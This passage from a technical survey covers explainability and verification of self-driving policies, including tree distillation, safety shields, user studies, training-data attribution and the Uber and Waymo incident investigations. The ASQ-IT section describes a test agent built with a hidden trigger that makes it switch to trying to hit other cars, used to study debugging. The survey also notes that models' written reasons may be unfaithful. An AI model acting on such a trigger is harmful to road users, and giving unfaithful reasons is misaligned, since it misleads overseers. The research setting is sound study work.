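Two policies can earn similar scores and still behave differently. In a simulation of a running animal, a VIPER tree with 9,757 nodes earned 4,014 points and the network earned 4,189, but the tree could have moved quite differently. A developer who wants to transfer a safety proof from the tree to the network needs to compare their actions state by state, particularly in the states where the constraint matters.

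The tests in a tree may also differ from how the network makes its decisions. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) compares two ways of extracting a tree from a network that drove in simulation using distances from 64 laser beams. Both trees responded to pedestrians and kerbs, but one gave more weight to obstacles directly ahead. Since both trees imitated the same network, an engineer could not tell from either tree alone how much weight the network gave to each obstacle.

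Extending a safety proof from the tree to the network would require proving that the two agree in every state, or at least wherever a disagreement could break the constraint. That means verifying the network itself, which the tree was supposed to avoid.

### Driving with the tree

The developer can eliminate the fidelity gap by discarding the network and using the tree to control the car, so that the proof applies directly to the driving policy. Schmidt et al. and Paleja et al. both take this approach, which can be a good choice for a limited task such as deciding when to overtake.

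An extracted tree can perform worse than the original network. In the lane-keeping task, copying the network into a tree with DAgger reduced the reward from 478.2 to 395.2, although training a tree directly recovered most of the loss. A more fundamental limitation is that these trees need symbolic inputs, such as distances and speeds. On the single-lane ring, the simulator gives the tree the position and speed of all 22 vehicles, values that a real car must get from its perception module.

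The repaired following-distance tree shows how perception errors affect the proof. At 20 m/s, the tree keeps the car's speed constant when the reported gap is 60 m. The constraint requires only 56.5 m, so the tree can tolerate an overestimate of up to 3.5 m. If the perception module reports 60 m when the true gap is 55 m, the car breaks the constraint even though the tree follows its rule correctly.

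An engineer can account for a known limit on perception error in the proof by raising each braking threshold by that amount. This does not help if the perception module misses the car ahead, because the error then has no useful limit. Bastani and colleagues consider symbolic inputs a reasonable restriction, since most proofs about behaviour over time need a symbolic model of the world anyway. But the restriction moves the unverified part of the system from planning to perception.

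A tree applied directly to camera pixels would not need a perception module, but it would lose its main advantage, interpretability. A test such as "is pixel 40,213 darker than 0.3?" is easy to evaluate, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about pedestrians or gaps.

### Scaling to larger policies

Trees for harder tasks can become too large to read, even when a solver can still check them. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) simplify extracted trees through a series of small edits. They rerun the policy after each edit and keep the change only if a statistical test shows that performance has not become meaningfully worse.

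This protects average performance but may not preserve a safety proof. An edit might remove a branch that prevents a collision in one run out of 100,000, and a test on a few hundred runs would probably not detect the change. A developer would therefore have to repeat the proof on the pruned tree.

Other researchers are extending the proofs to more capable models. *VESPA* (2026) cites work on verifying ensembles, in which many trees jointly determine the action, and on trees that control systems in continuous time. Ensembles can represent more complicated behaviour than one tree of the same depth, but an engineer can no longer follow a single path to the action, and a verifier has to consider how the leaves of different trees combine.

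*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty et al., 2026) keeps the neural policy and uses trees to explain a separate safety component called a shield. The shield blocks any action that is too risky, and the network chooses among the rest. This avoids the fidelity gap because the safety argument does not require the network's behavior to match a tree's.

The shield relies on a model of the world with a finite number of states and known probabilities of moving between them. The risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the probability of breaking the constraint within $h$ steps:

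$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1),$$

where $s'$ is a possible next state, $P$ is its probability, and the last term assumes that the car takes the safest available actions from then on. Suppose that keeping speed has a 10 percent chance of leading to a state with a risk of 0.3, and otherwise leads to a state with no risk. The risk of the action is 0.03, so a shield with a limit of 0.01 would block it.

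A complete shield is a table of allowed actions for thousands of states, and a single tree that represents it is often too large to understand. Rieder and colleagues therefore divide the explanation into three levels. In their example, a vehicle is 4 m from an obstacle and an operator asks why it may not keep its speed:

1. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. In a critical state, some actions are safe and others are not.
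2. The second tree explains that only braking is safe because the distance is below 5 m.
3. The third tree shows the consequences of keeping speed. The vehicle would move to 2 m from the obstacle, and even braking from there would lead to a collision within two more steps.

The first tree is global, while the other two explain particular situations. Together they are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. They explain why the shield blocked an action, but not why the network chose a particular action from those the shield allowed.

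The shield does not remove all risk. If every action exceeds the risk limit, it allows the least risky one, and the car may still crash. The shield also relies on perception, as a tree does, and on an assumed model of how other road users move.

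## Experiments that explain the same agent locally and globally

Researchers have mostly tested heat maps and decision trees on different models, so the results provide little evidence about which kind of explanation is more useful. A fairer test applies both kinds to the same agent, meaning a program that acts according to a policy. Huber, Weitz and colleagues ran such a test with 133 people, described in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021). Their agents played the video game Ms. Pac-Man instead of driving cars. In this game, the player eats pills in a maze and avoids ghosts.

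### Clips of the decisions that matter most

The global explanation was a video summary of five short clips, taken from a recording of 10,000 steps of play. An algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes as a standard benchmark, picks moments when the choice of action makes a large difference. Huber and colleagues calculated the importance of a state $s$ as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \operatorname{second\,highest}_a Q(s,a),$$

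where $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward that the agent expects after action $a$, as in VIPER. The original algorithm subtracts the lowest value instead, which makes importance the same as VIPER's weight for an agent that always takes its best action. That did not work well here because several of the game's nine joystick actions overlap. The agents ignored some of them, so the lowest value could be arbitrary.

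In the VIPER example of a car close behind a lorry, braking was worth 90 and accelerating 0. If changing lanes is worth 60, the state's importance is 30, the difference in value between the best two actions. On an empty road, where the best two actions are worth 90 and 89, the importance is 1. The algorithm picks the most important states first, skips any that closely resemble one it has already picked, and adds the ten steps before and after each.

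This ranking is weak for safety work because it relies on the agent's own estimates. An agent that has never learned to avoid pedestrians might estimate 90 for keeping its speed and 89 for braking, even with someone on the crossing. The importance is again 1, so the summary will probably leave out the moment an engineer most needs to see.

### Selected clips compared with heat maps

Huber and colleagues trained three agents with different rewards. One played for the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating "power pills", and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. All participants watched clips, since a heat map has to explain a particular moment. Depending on their group, they saw either important or randomly chosen moments, with or without a heat map over the video.

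Participants first named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct objects and losing them for wrong ones. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf.

| Clips | Heat maps | Average points for naming objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
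| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Seeing important clips clearly helped people name the right objects. Without heat maps, people who saw these clips also picked the better agent more often, but the difference between 65 and 71 percent could easily be chance. Heat maps made no statistically significant difference in either task. People who saw them with important clips wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies, scoring 2.13 points compared with 1.50, but this difference was not significant either ($p = 0.088$).

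People found the heat maps hard to read, which was part of the problem. Fewer than a third of the written justifications mentioned them. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good because its map highlighted many areas, when the agent had not yet learned what to look at. The maps also depended too little on the network's last layers to distinguish one action from another, a fault similar to the one in PilotNet's maps. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this type of heat map, laid over moving video for an audience of mostly non-experts, than against local explanations in general.

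A follow-up with a different local explanation supports this reading. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to estimate each part of their reward separately, so that

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a),$$

where $c$ is one part of the reward, such as the points for speeding up. A bar chart then shows how much each part contributes to the value of an action. In a highway simulator, 127 people had to work out whether each agent cared more about speeding up, changing lanes or staying in the right-hand lane. The bars helped them significantly, while important clips did not. In Ms. Pac-Man, with 159 people, both helped.

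One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, which made its priorities hard to tell apart. People answered correctly 55 percent of the time when they saw bars for important moments, 44 percent with bars for random moments, 26 percent with only clips of important moments, and 18 percent with only clips of random moments. But Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars, which come close to displaying the answer. The bars would help less with a question about following distance unless the reward had a separate part for it.

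In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024) asked people about safe and vulnerable agents under deliberate attack. A global graph of the agent's behaviour was about as useful with local risk estimates as without them, and both versions were more useful than local explanations alone. This task is closer to verification, though these agents did not drive either.

### Searching recorded driving for a broken rule

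A handful of automatically selected clips may not show the situation an engineer needs to check a particular constraint. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the user describe the situation, then searches recordings of an agent in a highway simulator and plays the clips that match.

A program first labels every recorded frame with simple facts, such as "lane-2" or "behind" (the agent is behind another car). The user picks labels from menus for the start and end of the clip and can add a condition on what happens between them. The system turns these choices into a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include $G$ ("always"), $F$ ("eventually") and $X$ ("in the next frame").

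This logic can also express safety constraints. Suppose that the agent must never move from lane 2 into lane 3 when another car is alongside in lane 3. The simulator draws lane 3 below lane 2, so assume that the label "above" marks frames in which the agent has a car directly beside it in the next lane down. The constraint is then

$$G\big((\text{lane-2} \wedge \text{above}) \rightarrow \neg X\,\text{lane-3}\big),$$

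which reads "whenever the agent is in lane 2 with a car beside it, it is not in lane 3 in the next frame". To check the constraint, an engineer searches for clips that break it:

$$\text{lane-2} \wedge \text{above} \wedge X\,\text{lane-3}.$$

If three consecutive frames have the labels {lane-2}, {lane-2, above} and {lane-3}, the second and third frames match. The search reads the recording forwards until it reaches the end of a match, reads backwards to find where the match begins, and then continues forwards from the end of the match. Over ten test queries, the search took an average of 0.19 seconds.

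The menus cannot express this exact formula. A menu query that starts in lane 2 above a car and ends in lane 3 would also return clips in which the agent sensibly waits for the other car to pass. The search accepts any formula in this logic, but to use this one, an engineer would need to bypass the menus and remove the system's minimum clip length, which could discard a match of only two frames.

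The search can cover the whole recording, unlike a five-clip summary. If it finds no match and the labels are correct, the agent followed the rule in every recorded frame, but the recording is only a sample of the operational design domain.

The wording of a query can also exclude failures. A search for clips in which the agent gets from lane 3 to lane 1 returns only successful attempts, no matter how often the agent crashed in other attempts. The researchers had to explain this to one participant, who had hoped such a query would reveal failures.

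Participants also asked for speeds and distances, which the menus lacked. A programmer could add a label for "gap below $d_{\min}$", since the simulator records the positions and speeds that the RSS formula uses.

### How well people used the queries

In the first of two user studies, 40 people without specialist training answered six multiple-choice questions about queries and the clips or descriptions that matched them. Amitai and colleagues excluded two who had finished suspiciously fast. About 90 percent of the remaining 38 answered correctly on four of the questions, and the group did better than random guessing on all six. Most errors came from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip or from confusing "behind" with "in front of". The second mistake would be serious when checking following distance, because the engineer would examine the gap to the wrong car.

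The second study gave 13 graduate students a faulty agent to debug. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car, then it switched to a different policy and tried to hit other cars. The students watched two clips of the fault and guessed what triggered it. Eight of them then tested their guesses with ASQ-IT, while the other five could watch 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

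| Tool | Average score before using it (0 to 3) | Average score after | Exact trigger in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 |
| Selected clips | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

Three students who were shown selected clips abandoned the correct answer for one that was too general. One complained that watching more clips of the same behaviour did not help refute a guess. With ASQ-IT, a student could search for cases where the agent was above a car in another lane and check whether it still drove normally.

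These numbers are too small to show that ASQ-IT leads to more correct answers. If the tool made no difference, at least four of the five correct answers would fall in the larger group about 32 percent of the time. The choice of fault also favoured ASQ-IT, because its menus contained both parts of the trigger. Both tools explain behaviour globally, so the study compares two ways of choosing clips and does not test local explanations.

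### D'BEAST: tracing decisions to training mistakes

A matching clip shows that an agent broke a rule but not why it learned to. To find out why, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained a driving agent in the CARLA simulator and recorded every update to what it had learned. Some updates followed mistakes, such as leaving the road, touching the lane edge, or driving at 1.5 m/s or more within 4 m of a pedestrian in or entering the car's path.

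The agent has no neural network. It stores the value of each action in a lookup table and updates it by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $\alpha$ the step size and $\gamma$ a discount on future rewards. If the attempt ends, for example because the car has left the road, the term with $\gamma$ disappears. Because the table is so simple, the researchers can start from an earlier copy, replay the recorded updates in order and leave some out. They compared three versions:

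- the complete agent, with all updates;
- an agent without the updates that followed mistakes;
- an agent with those updates but without the penalties for the mistakes.

Suppose an action has a value of 40 and the update uses a step size of 0.1. The action earns 1 point for progress but takes the car off the road, which brings a penalty of 100 points. The complete agent lowers the value to $40 + 0.1 \times (-99 - 40) = 26.1$. Without the penalty, the value still falls to $40 + 0.1 \times (1 - 40) = 36.1$, because the attempt is over and the car can earn nothing more. Without the update, the value stays at 40.

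### The global result

Training had six stages, each starting with the table from the previous one. The final task was a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. For each stage, the researchers removed only that stage's mistakes or penalties and tested the agents from the same 40 starting positions.

| Stage | Goals reached, complete agent | Goals reached, mistakes removed | Goals reached, only penalties removed |
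|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the full task, removing the mistakes from the last 1,200 training episodes made the finished agent's success collapse. Those mistakes made up 22 percent of the updates in those episodes. Irfan and colleagues did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison, so part of the collapse may come from the number of updates removed. In four of the other five stages, removing the mistakes changed the result by at most two of the 40 starts.

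In the pedestrian stage, removing only the penalties did far more damage than removing the mistakes altogether, probably because a car that passes too close to a pedestrian still earns points for progress. Without the penalty, training can reinforce that behaviour.

### The local result and training episode 435

For the local explanations, the researchers used starts where the complete agent reached the goal but an altered agent failed. From the last two seconds of each failed run, they took the latest decision where the complete agent would have acted differently. This gave 47 distinct decisions. For each one, they searched for the smallest group of mistakes that changed the complete agent's choice when either the mistakes or their penalties were removed.

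In 46 of the 47 cases, the complete agent then chose the same action as the failing one. The median group contained a single mistake. Removing the same number of randomly chosen mistakes from elsewhere never changed the decision.

In one case, the complete agent steers left and brakes where the failing agent drives straight on and accelerates. The search traced the complete agent's choice to training episode 435, in which the car went off the road after driving straight on and accelerating from the same state. This event lowered the value of driving straight on and accelerating from 41.65 to 32.53. The table shows how the event affects the choice.

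| Training record | Lead of "left and brake" over "straight and accelerate" | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 | Left and brake |
| Penalty for this event removed | 0.48 | Left and brake |
| Whole event removed | −1.49 | Straight and accelerate |

The event shifted the comparison by 7.63 points, of which the penalty accounted for 5.66. The remaining 1.97 points came from the ordinary reward and the end of the attempt, and were just enough to keep the agent braking without the penalty.

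The answers can be this precise partly because many of the agent's choices are close. In the full task, the median gap between its two best actions was only 0.009, so a small edit could often reverse a choice. For 26 decisions, the record also contained ordinary training steps in which the failing agent's action was taken in the same state without a penalty. Removing these steps changed the choice in six cases.

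To test whether the explained decisions also affected the drive, the researchers let an altered agent drive towards a failure and handed control to the complete agent at the explained decision. It reached the goal in three of nine valid runs. Without the mistakes identified by the search, it failed in all nine. In the other six runs, the handover came at most four steps before the car left the road, which was too late to recover.

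### Limits of the D'BEAST experiment

The agent chooses among nine actions using seven coarse features, including its speed, its position in the lane and the gap to an object, so different road situations can have the same feature values. It drives fixed routes, and the test positions varied by at most half a metre sideways and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in heading. The researchers trained each stage only once. Replaying the record also differs from retraining without the mistakes, because a new agent would explore other situations. With a neural network, researchers would have to estimate each event's influence instead of replaying table entries exactly, and then test whether those estimates are faithful.

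For this agent, the global comparison showed that the final stage's mistakes mattered to its driving as a whole, and the local search identified which of them determined a particular choice. An engineer could use the local search to find the training event behind a braking decision, but not to conclude that the car will brake whenever it should. The complete agent failed from seven of the 40 starting positions, and the local search did not examine those failures because it covered only successful starts.

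## Crash and recall investigations: explanations from vehicle records

The D'BEAST researchers could replay everything their agent had learned, but investigators of a crash or traffic violation on a public road have only what the car recorded and what its developer tells them. Investigators used such records to explain a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, almost second by second. Since 2025, Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, and the explanations for those violations have been harder to turn into a lasting fix.

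### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

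The car's software was modular. The perception module used lidar, radar and cameras to detect objects, and labelled each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The prediction module then estimated where the object would go from its goal and its tracking history, which was the series of positions where the sensors had detected it. The goal depended on the kind of object and its location, so the software generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

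The software stopped using an object's history whenever the object's label changed. It also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary. The table shows how this affected Herzberg's predicted path as the car approached at about 44 mph (20 m/s).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
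| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
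| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software kept losing the evidence that she was crossing because it discarded her earlier positions when it changed her label. Suppose a pedestrian is 6.0, 5.3 and then 4.6 m to the side of the car's path, at half-second intervals. These positions show that she is walking towards the path at 1.4 m/s and will reach it in 3.3 seconds. If her label changes at the third position, the software has only the 4.6 m position, which is not enough to calculate a speed.

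Uber had deliberately added the one-second delay in braking because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it withheld braking for a second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. After the delay, the car would brake up to its limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

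A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the wrong prediction mattered more than the delay. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and kept within its braking limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, instead of 39 mph. Stopping from 44.6 mph within those limits would have taken about 42 m. The car was about 48 m from her 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. With the right prediction at that moment, the car would have had just enough room to stop.

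The log also shows why the car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph before the alert. It had started slowing for a right turn on its route, under a plan it had generated 3.6 seconds before impact. An investigator with only the speed record could have written the plausible but unfaithful explanation that the car was responding late to the pedestrian.

### From one crash to a fact about the design

The log alone is a local explanation. The NTSB reached a more general finding by combining the log with a description of the rules behind each entry. The rule about tracking history applied to every object whose label changed, on every road where Uber tested. Another rule assigned pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

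That wording is a little too strong because, according to the report, the software might predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed if it kept detecting her and labelling her as a pedestrian. The missing goal was dangerous in combination with unstable labels. If the software had given pedestrians a goal everywhere but still discarded their history, the same fault would have remained for anyone the car mislabelled.

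Investigators could get this far because the software was modular and the car stored the label, the predicted path and the plan as separate quantities that a person could read. An end-to-end model may have no such quantities to store, and written reasons like Alpamayo's may not faithfully describe how the model chose its action.

Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, but this testing had not led the company to correct the design. Afterwards, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the company told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and triggered braking more than four seconds before impact. This resembles an intervention test, but Uber had changed several parts of the system, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the history.

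Investigators also had to look beyond the software to determine the cause of the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's poor assessment of safety risks contributed. The Volvo's own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, might have saved Herzberg. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, it prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

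### Waymo's explanation for passing school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. A car that drives on while the stop arm is out violates this constraint.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The car came out of a side street, passed close to children getting off the bus, and turned left around the front of it, according to the media report.

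In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. Its filing, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes the fault roughly as follows:

1. The car stops, or begins to stop, for a school bus.
2. The software, which has features to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, concludes that the car may be in the way.
3. The car drives on to clear the way, although the bus still has its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

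Those features already existed, but according to Waymo, the fault appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts the intentions of other road users. An update to prediction therefore made the car break a rule about when to move. An engineer who had checked the features before the release would have had to check them again afterward. Similarly, a global explanation of one trajectory predictor may not apply to a retrained copy.

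Waymo installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. The update also included "other enhancements" around school buses, which the filing does not describe.

Waymo's explanation is more general than the Tempe log because it covers a whole type of event and identifies the software release that caused it, but it is harder for an outsider to check. The filing refers to "successful validation" but does not include how many of the recorded incidents the explanation accounts for, or whether the corrected software kept the vehicle stopped when engineers replayed them.

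Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation "simply does not match up with the videos". The explanation begins with the car yielding to the bus, but Koopman points out that in many incidents the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. The videos don't show what the software concluded, and the enhancements, which Waymo did not describe, may have addressed these cases. Still, Waymo's public account looks incomplete at the least.

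### Violations after the fix

No complete public count of the violations exists. The available figures come from different bodies and measure different things.

| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Violations in the Austin school district's letter to Waymo, by 24 November 2025 | 19 |
| Violations confirmed by the Austin district, by mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Violations recorded by Atlanta's public schools | 6 |
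| Citations that Waymo linked to the recalled fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| All incidents known to NHTSA | Confidential |

The first figure comes from Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, and the second from School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Atlanta figure comes from a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Together, the two districts therefore recorded at least 30 violations. The true number is probably higher, since bus cameras revealed many of the known cases.

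An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

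Fully repairing the fault in the recall would not have prevented this incident. A person had told the car that there was no active signal to obey, so the car did not need to conclude that it was blocking the bus. The constraint covers the outcome regardless of its cause, so it holds only if every way of violating it is prevented, and an explanation of one incident identifies only one of those ways.

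It is still unclear whether the fix worked. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into the adequacy of an earlier recall, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will examine the fix and the causes of the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the …* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, although it can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour considerably and has received no citations since March.

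That is encouraging, but violations can occur without leading to citations. The first event that Waymo linked to the fault, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

### Explaining incidents and measuring the fleet

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires Waymo to explain briefly how its software reached the decisions behind each collision or possible violation, and to supply video synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. If this material does not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo must add views of whatever else influenced the decision. The requested data are similar to the record that investigators had in Tempe.

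In the same letter, NHTSA asks how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus. That number is needed to calculate how often the cars break the rule. NHTSA made an almost identical demand for explanations after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, but the public copy of Waymo's reply includes only the questions and not the answers, so outsiders cannot judge how good such explanations are.

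Waymo's safety chief said in January that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, as Education Week (2026) reported. Suppose that the number is 2,000 and that the cars pass $n$ buses in a row without a violation. If the chance of a violation is $p$ each time and the encounters are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the cars break the rule with probability $p$ in each encounter, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ encounters falls to 5 percent when $n$ is about $3/p$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the cars break the rule less than once in 100,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 300,000 encounters without a violation. At 2,000 encounters a week, that would take almost three years, not counting holidays.

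A good overall safety record does not show that a car follows every safety rule. When Waymo announced the recall, it said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That figure averages over all driving, so a car can be much safer than a person on most streets and still pass school buses illegally.

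Waymo also says that its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman disputes this by dividing Austin's 24 violations by roughly 200 Waymo cars, which gives 12 per 100 cars, compared with about 1 percent for human drivers. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi can spend far more of the day on the road than a private car and so meets more buses. Violations per encounter would be a better measure, but those numbers are not public.

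Koopman's point about repeat offences is stronger. An official in Austin said that about 98 percent of the drivers who received a school bus violation in one semester did not receive a second. Robotaxis with the same software share its faults, so citing one car does not prevent repeat violations until the company finds the cause and updates the fleet.

### What approval rules ask for

NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 per day for each failure to answer its questions, but it asked those questions only after the violations had begun. The NTSB's Tempe report had already criticised the lack of prior checks, finding that federal guidance provided no means of evaluating an automated driving system. It also recommended requiring safety self-assessments from companies that test such systems on public roads, a recommendation NHTSA (2020) repeats in its reply. These assessments are the companies'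 own accounts of their safety measures and need not explain any particular decision.

In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 157, a vehicle type with automated lane keeping must have a recorder to be approved for sale. The recorder stores the date and time of certain events, including the system switching on, prompting the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre and detecting a collision. Some entries must also include a reason from a fixed list, such as the driver overriding the steering. This log could establish whether the system or a person was driving, but it would not have to contain the changing labels and predicted paths that explained the Tempe crash.

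The UN's broader text on automated driving systems relies on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe in its operational design domain. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization, specifies a similar argument for AI components. It is voluntary, so it cannot by itself require a manufacturer to explain a model.

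A developer can use explanations as evidence in a safety case, for example to show that engineers found and removed the cause of a fault. The safety case must also give reason to believe that the developer's process would catch causes nobody has found yet. Koopman calls the school bus incidents "a collapse of Waymo's safety argument" because the violations continued after Waymo had validated a fix and installed it on every affected car.

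## The cost of running explanations in a moving car

A monitor in a moving car can use an explanation only if it is ready within a fraction of a second. The time needed to produce it depends mainly on how many times the method has to run the driving model and how long each run takes on the car's computer.

### The 100 ms time budget

Developers commonly allow driving software 100 ms to turn sensor data into a decision. *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) bases this figure on human reactions. The fastest human action takes 100 to 150 ms, and Lin and colleagues argue that an automated car should be faster. Most drivers are much slower, needing 0.96 s to release the accelerator and 2.2 s to reach full braking. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the real requirement is largely undefined, so 100 ms is a convention rather than a proven safety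 limit. It does fit current sensor rates, since Alpamayo 1 receives ten sets of camera images a second, or one every 100 ms (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*).

Lin and colleagues say that each decision should take at most 100 ms and that a new one should follow at least every 100 ms. The two delays can add up. If a pedestrian steps out just after the cameras take an image, the next image comes almost 100 ms later and the decision another 100 ms after that. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 2 m in 100 ms, so it may travel almost 4 m before it responds.

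If the car has to wait for an explanation before acting, the delay also adds to the response time in the RSS formula. In the earlier example, raising the response time from 1 to 1.1 s increases the minimum gap from 56.5 to 59.8 m. The increase is more than the 2 m the car would travel in 0.1 s at constant speed because the formula assumes that the car may accelerate during the response time. An explanation that runs alongside the driving software does not add this delay, as long as it does not slow that software down.

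The slowest frames matter more than the average. On ordinary processors, the localisation software that Lin and colleagues tested took 40.8 ms on average but at least 294.2 ms for one frame in 10,000. At ten frames a second, a delay that long happens about every 17 minutes, and the car covers almost 6 m in that time. One combination of processors and graphics cards met the 100 ms limit on average but missed it in the slowest frames.

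Explanation methods that run a network a fixed number of times take roughly the same time for every frame, but longer written reasons take more time to generate. On a DGX Spark, a desktop computer from NVIDIA, Jeon and colleagues measured 10.12 tokens per second for Alpamayo 1. At that speed, its usual reason of 11 to 20 tokens takes 1.1 to 2.0 s, and one that reached the software's limit of 256 tokens would take 25 s. Jeon and colleagues never saw more than 20 tokens, but they kept the high limit because a lower one might harm the model's reasoning.

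### What current vehicle computers can do

NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* lists two widely used vehicle computers. The older, Orin, performs up to 254 trillion simple (8-bit) operations a second and has 32 GB of memory. The newer, Thor, performs up to 1,000 trillion and has 64 GB. NVIDIA says its equivalent computer in 2016 performed 24 trillion.

Memory speed has grown much less, from 200 GB per second on Orin to 273 on Thor. This often sets the pace for large models, because the computer has to fetch billions of weights from memory. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates the shortest possible running time as

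$$T_{\min} = \sum_o \max\left(\frac{F_o}{R}, \frac{B_o}{W}\right),$$

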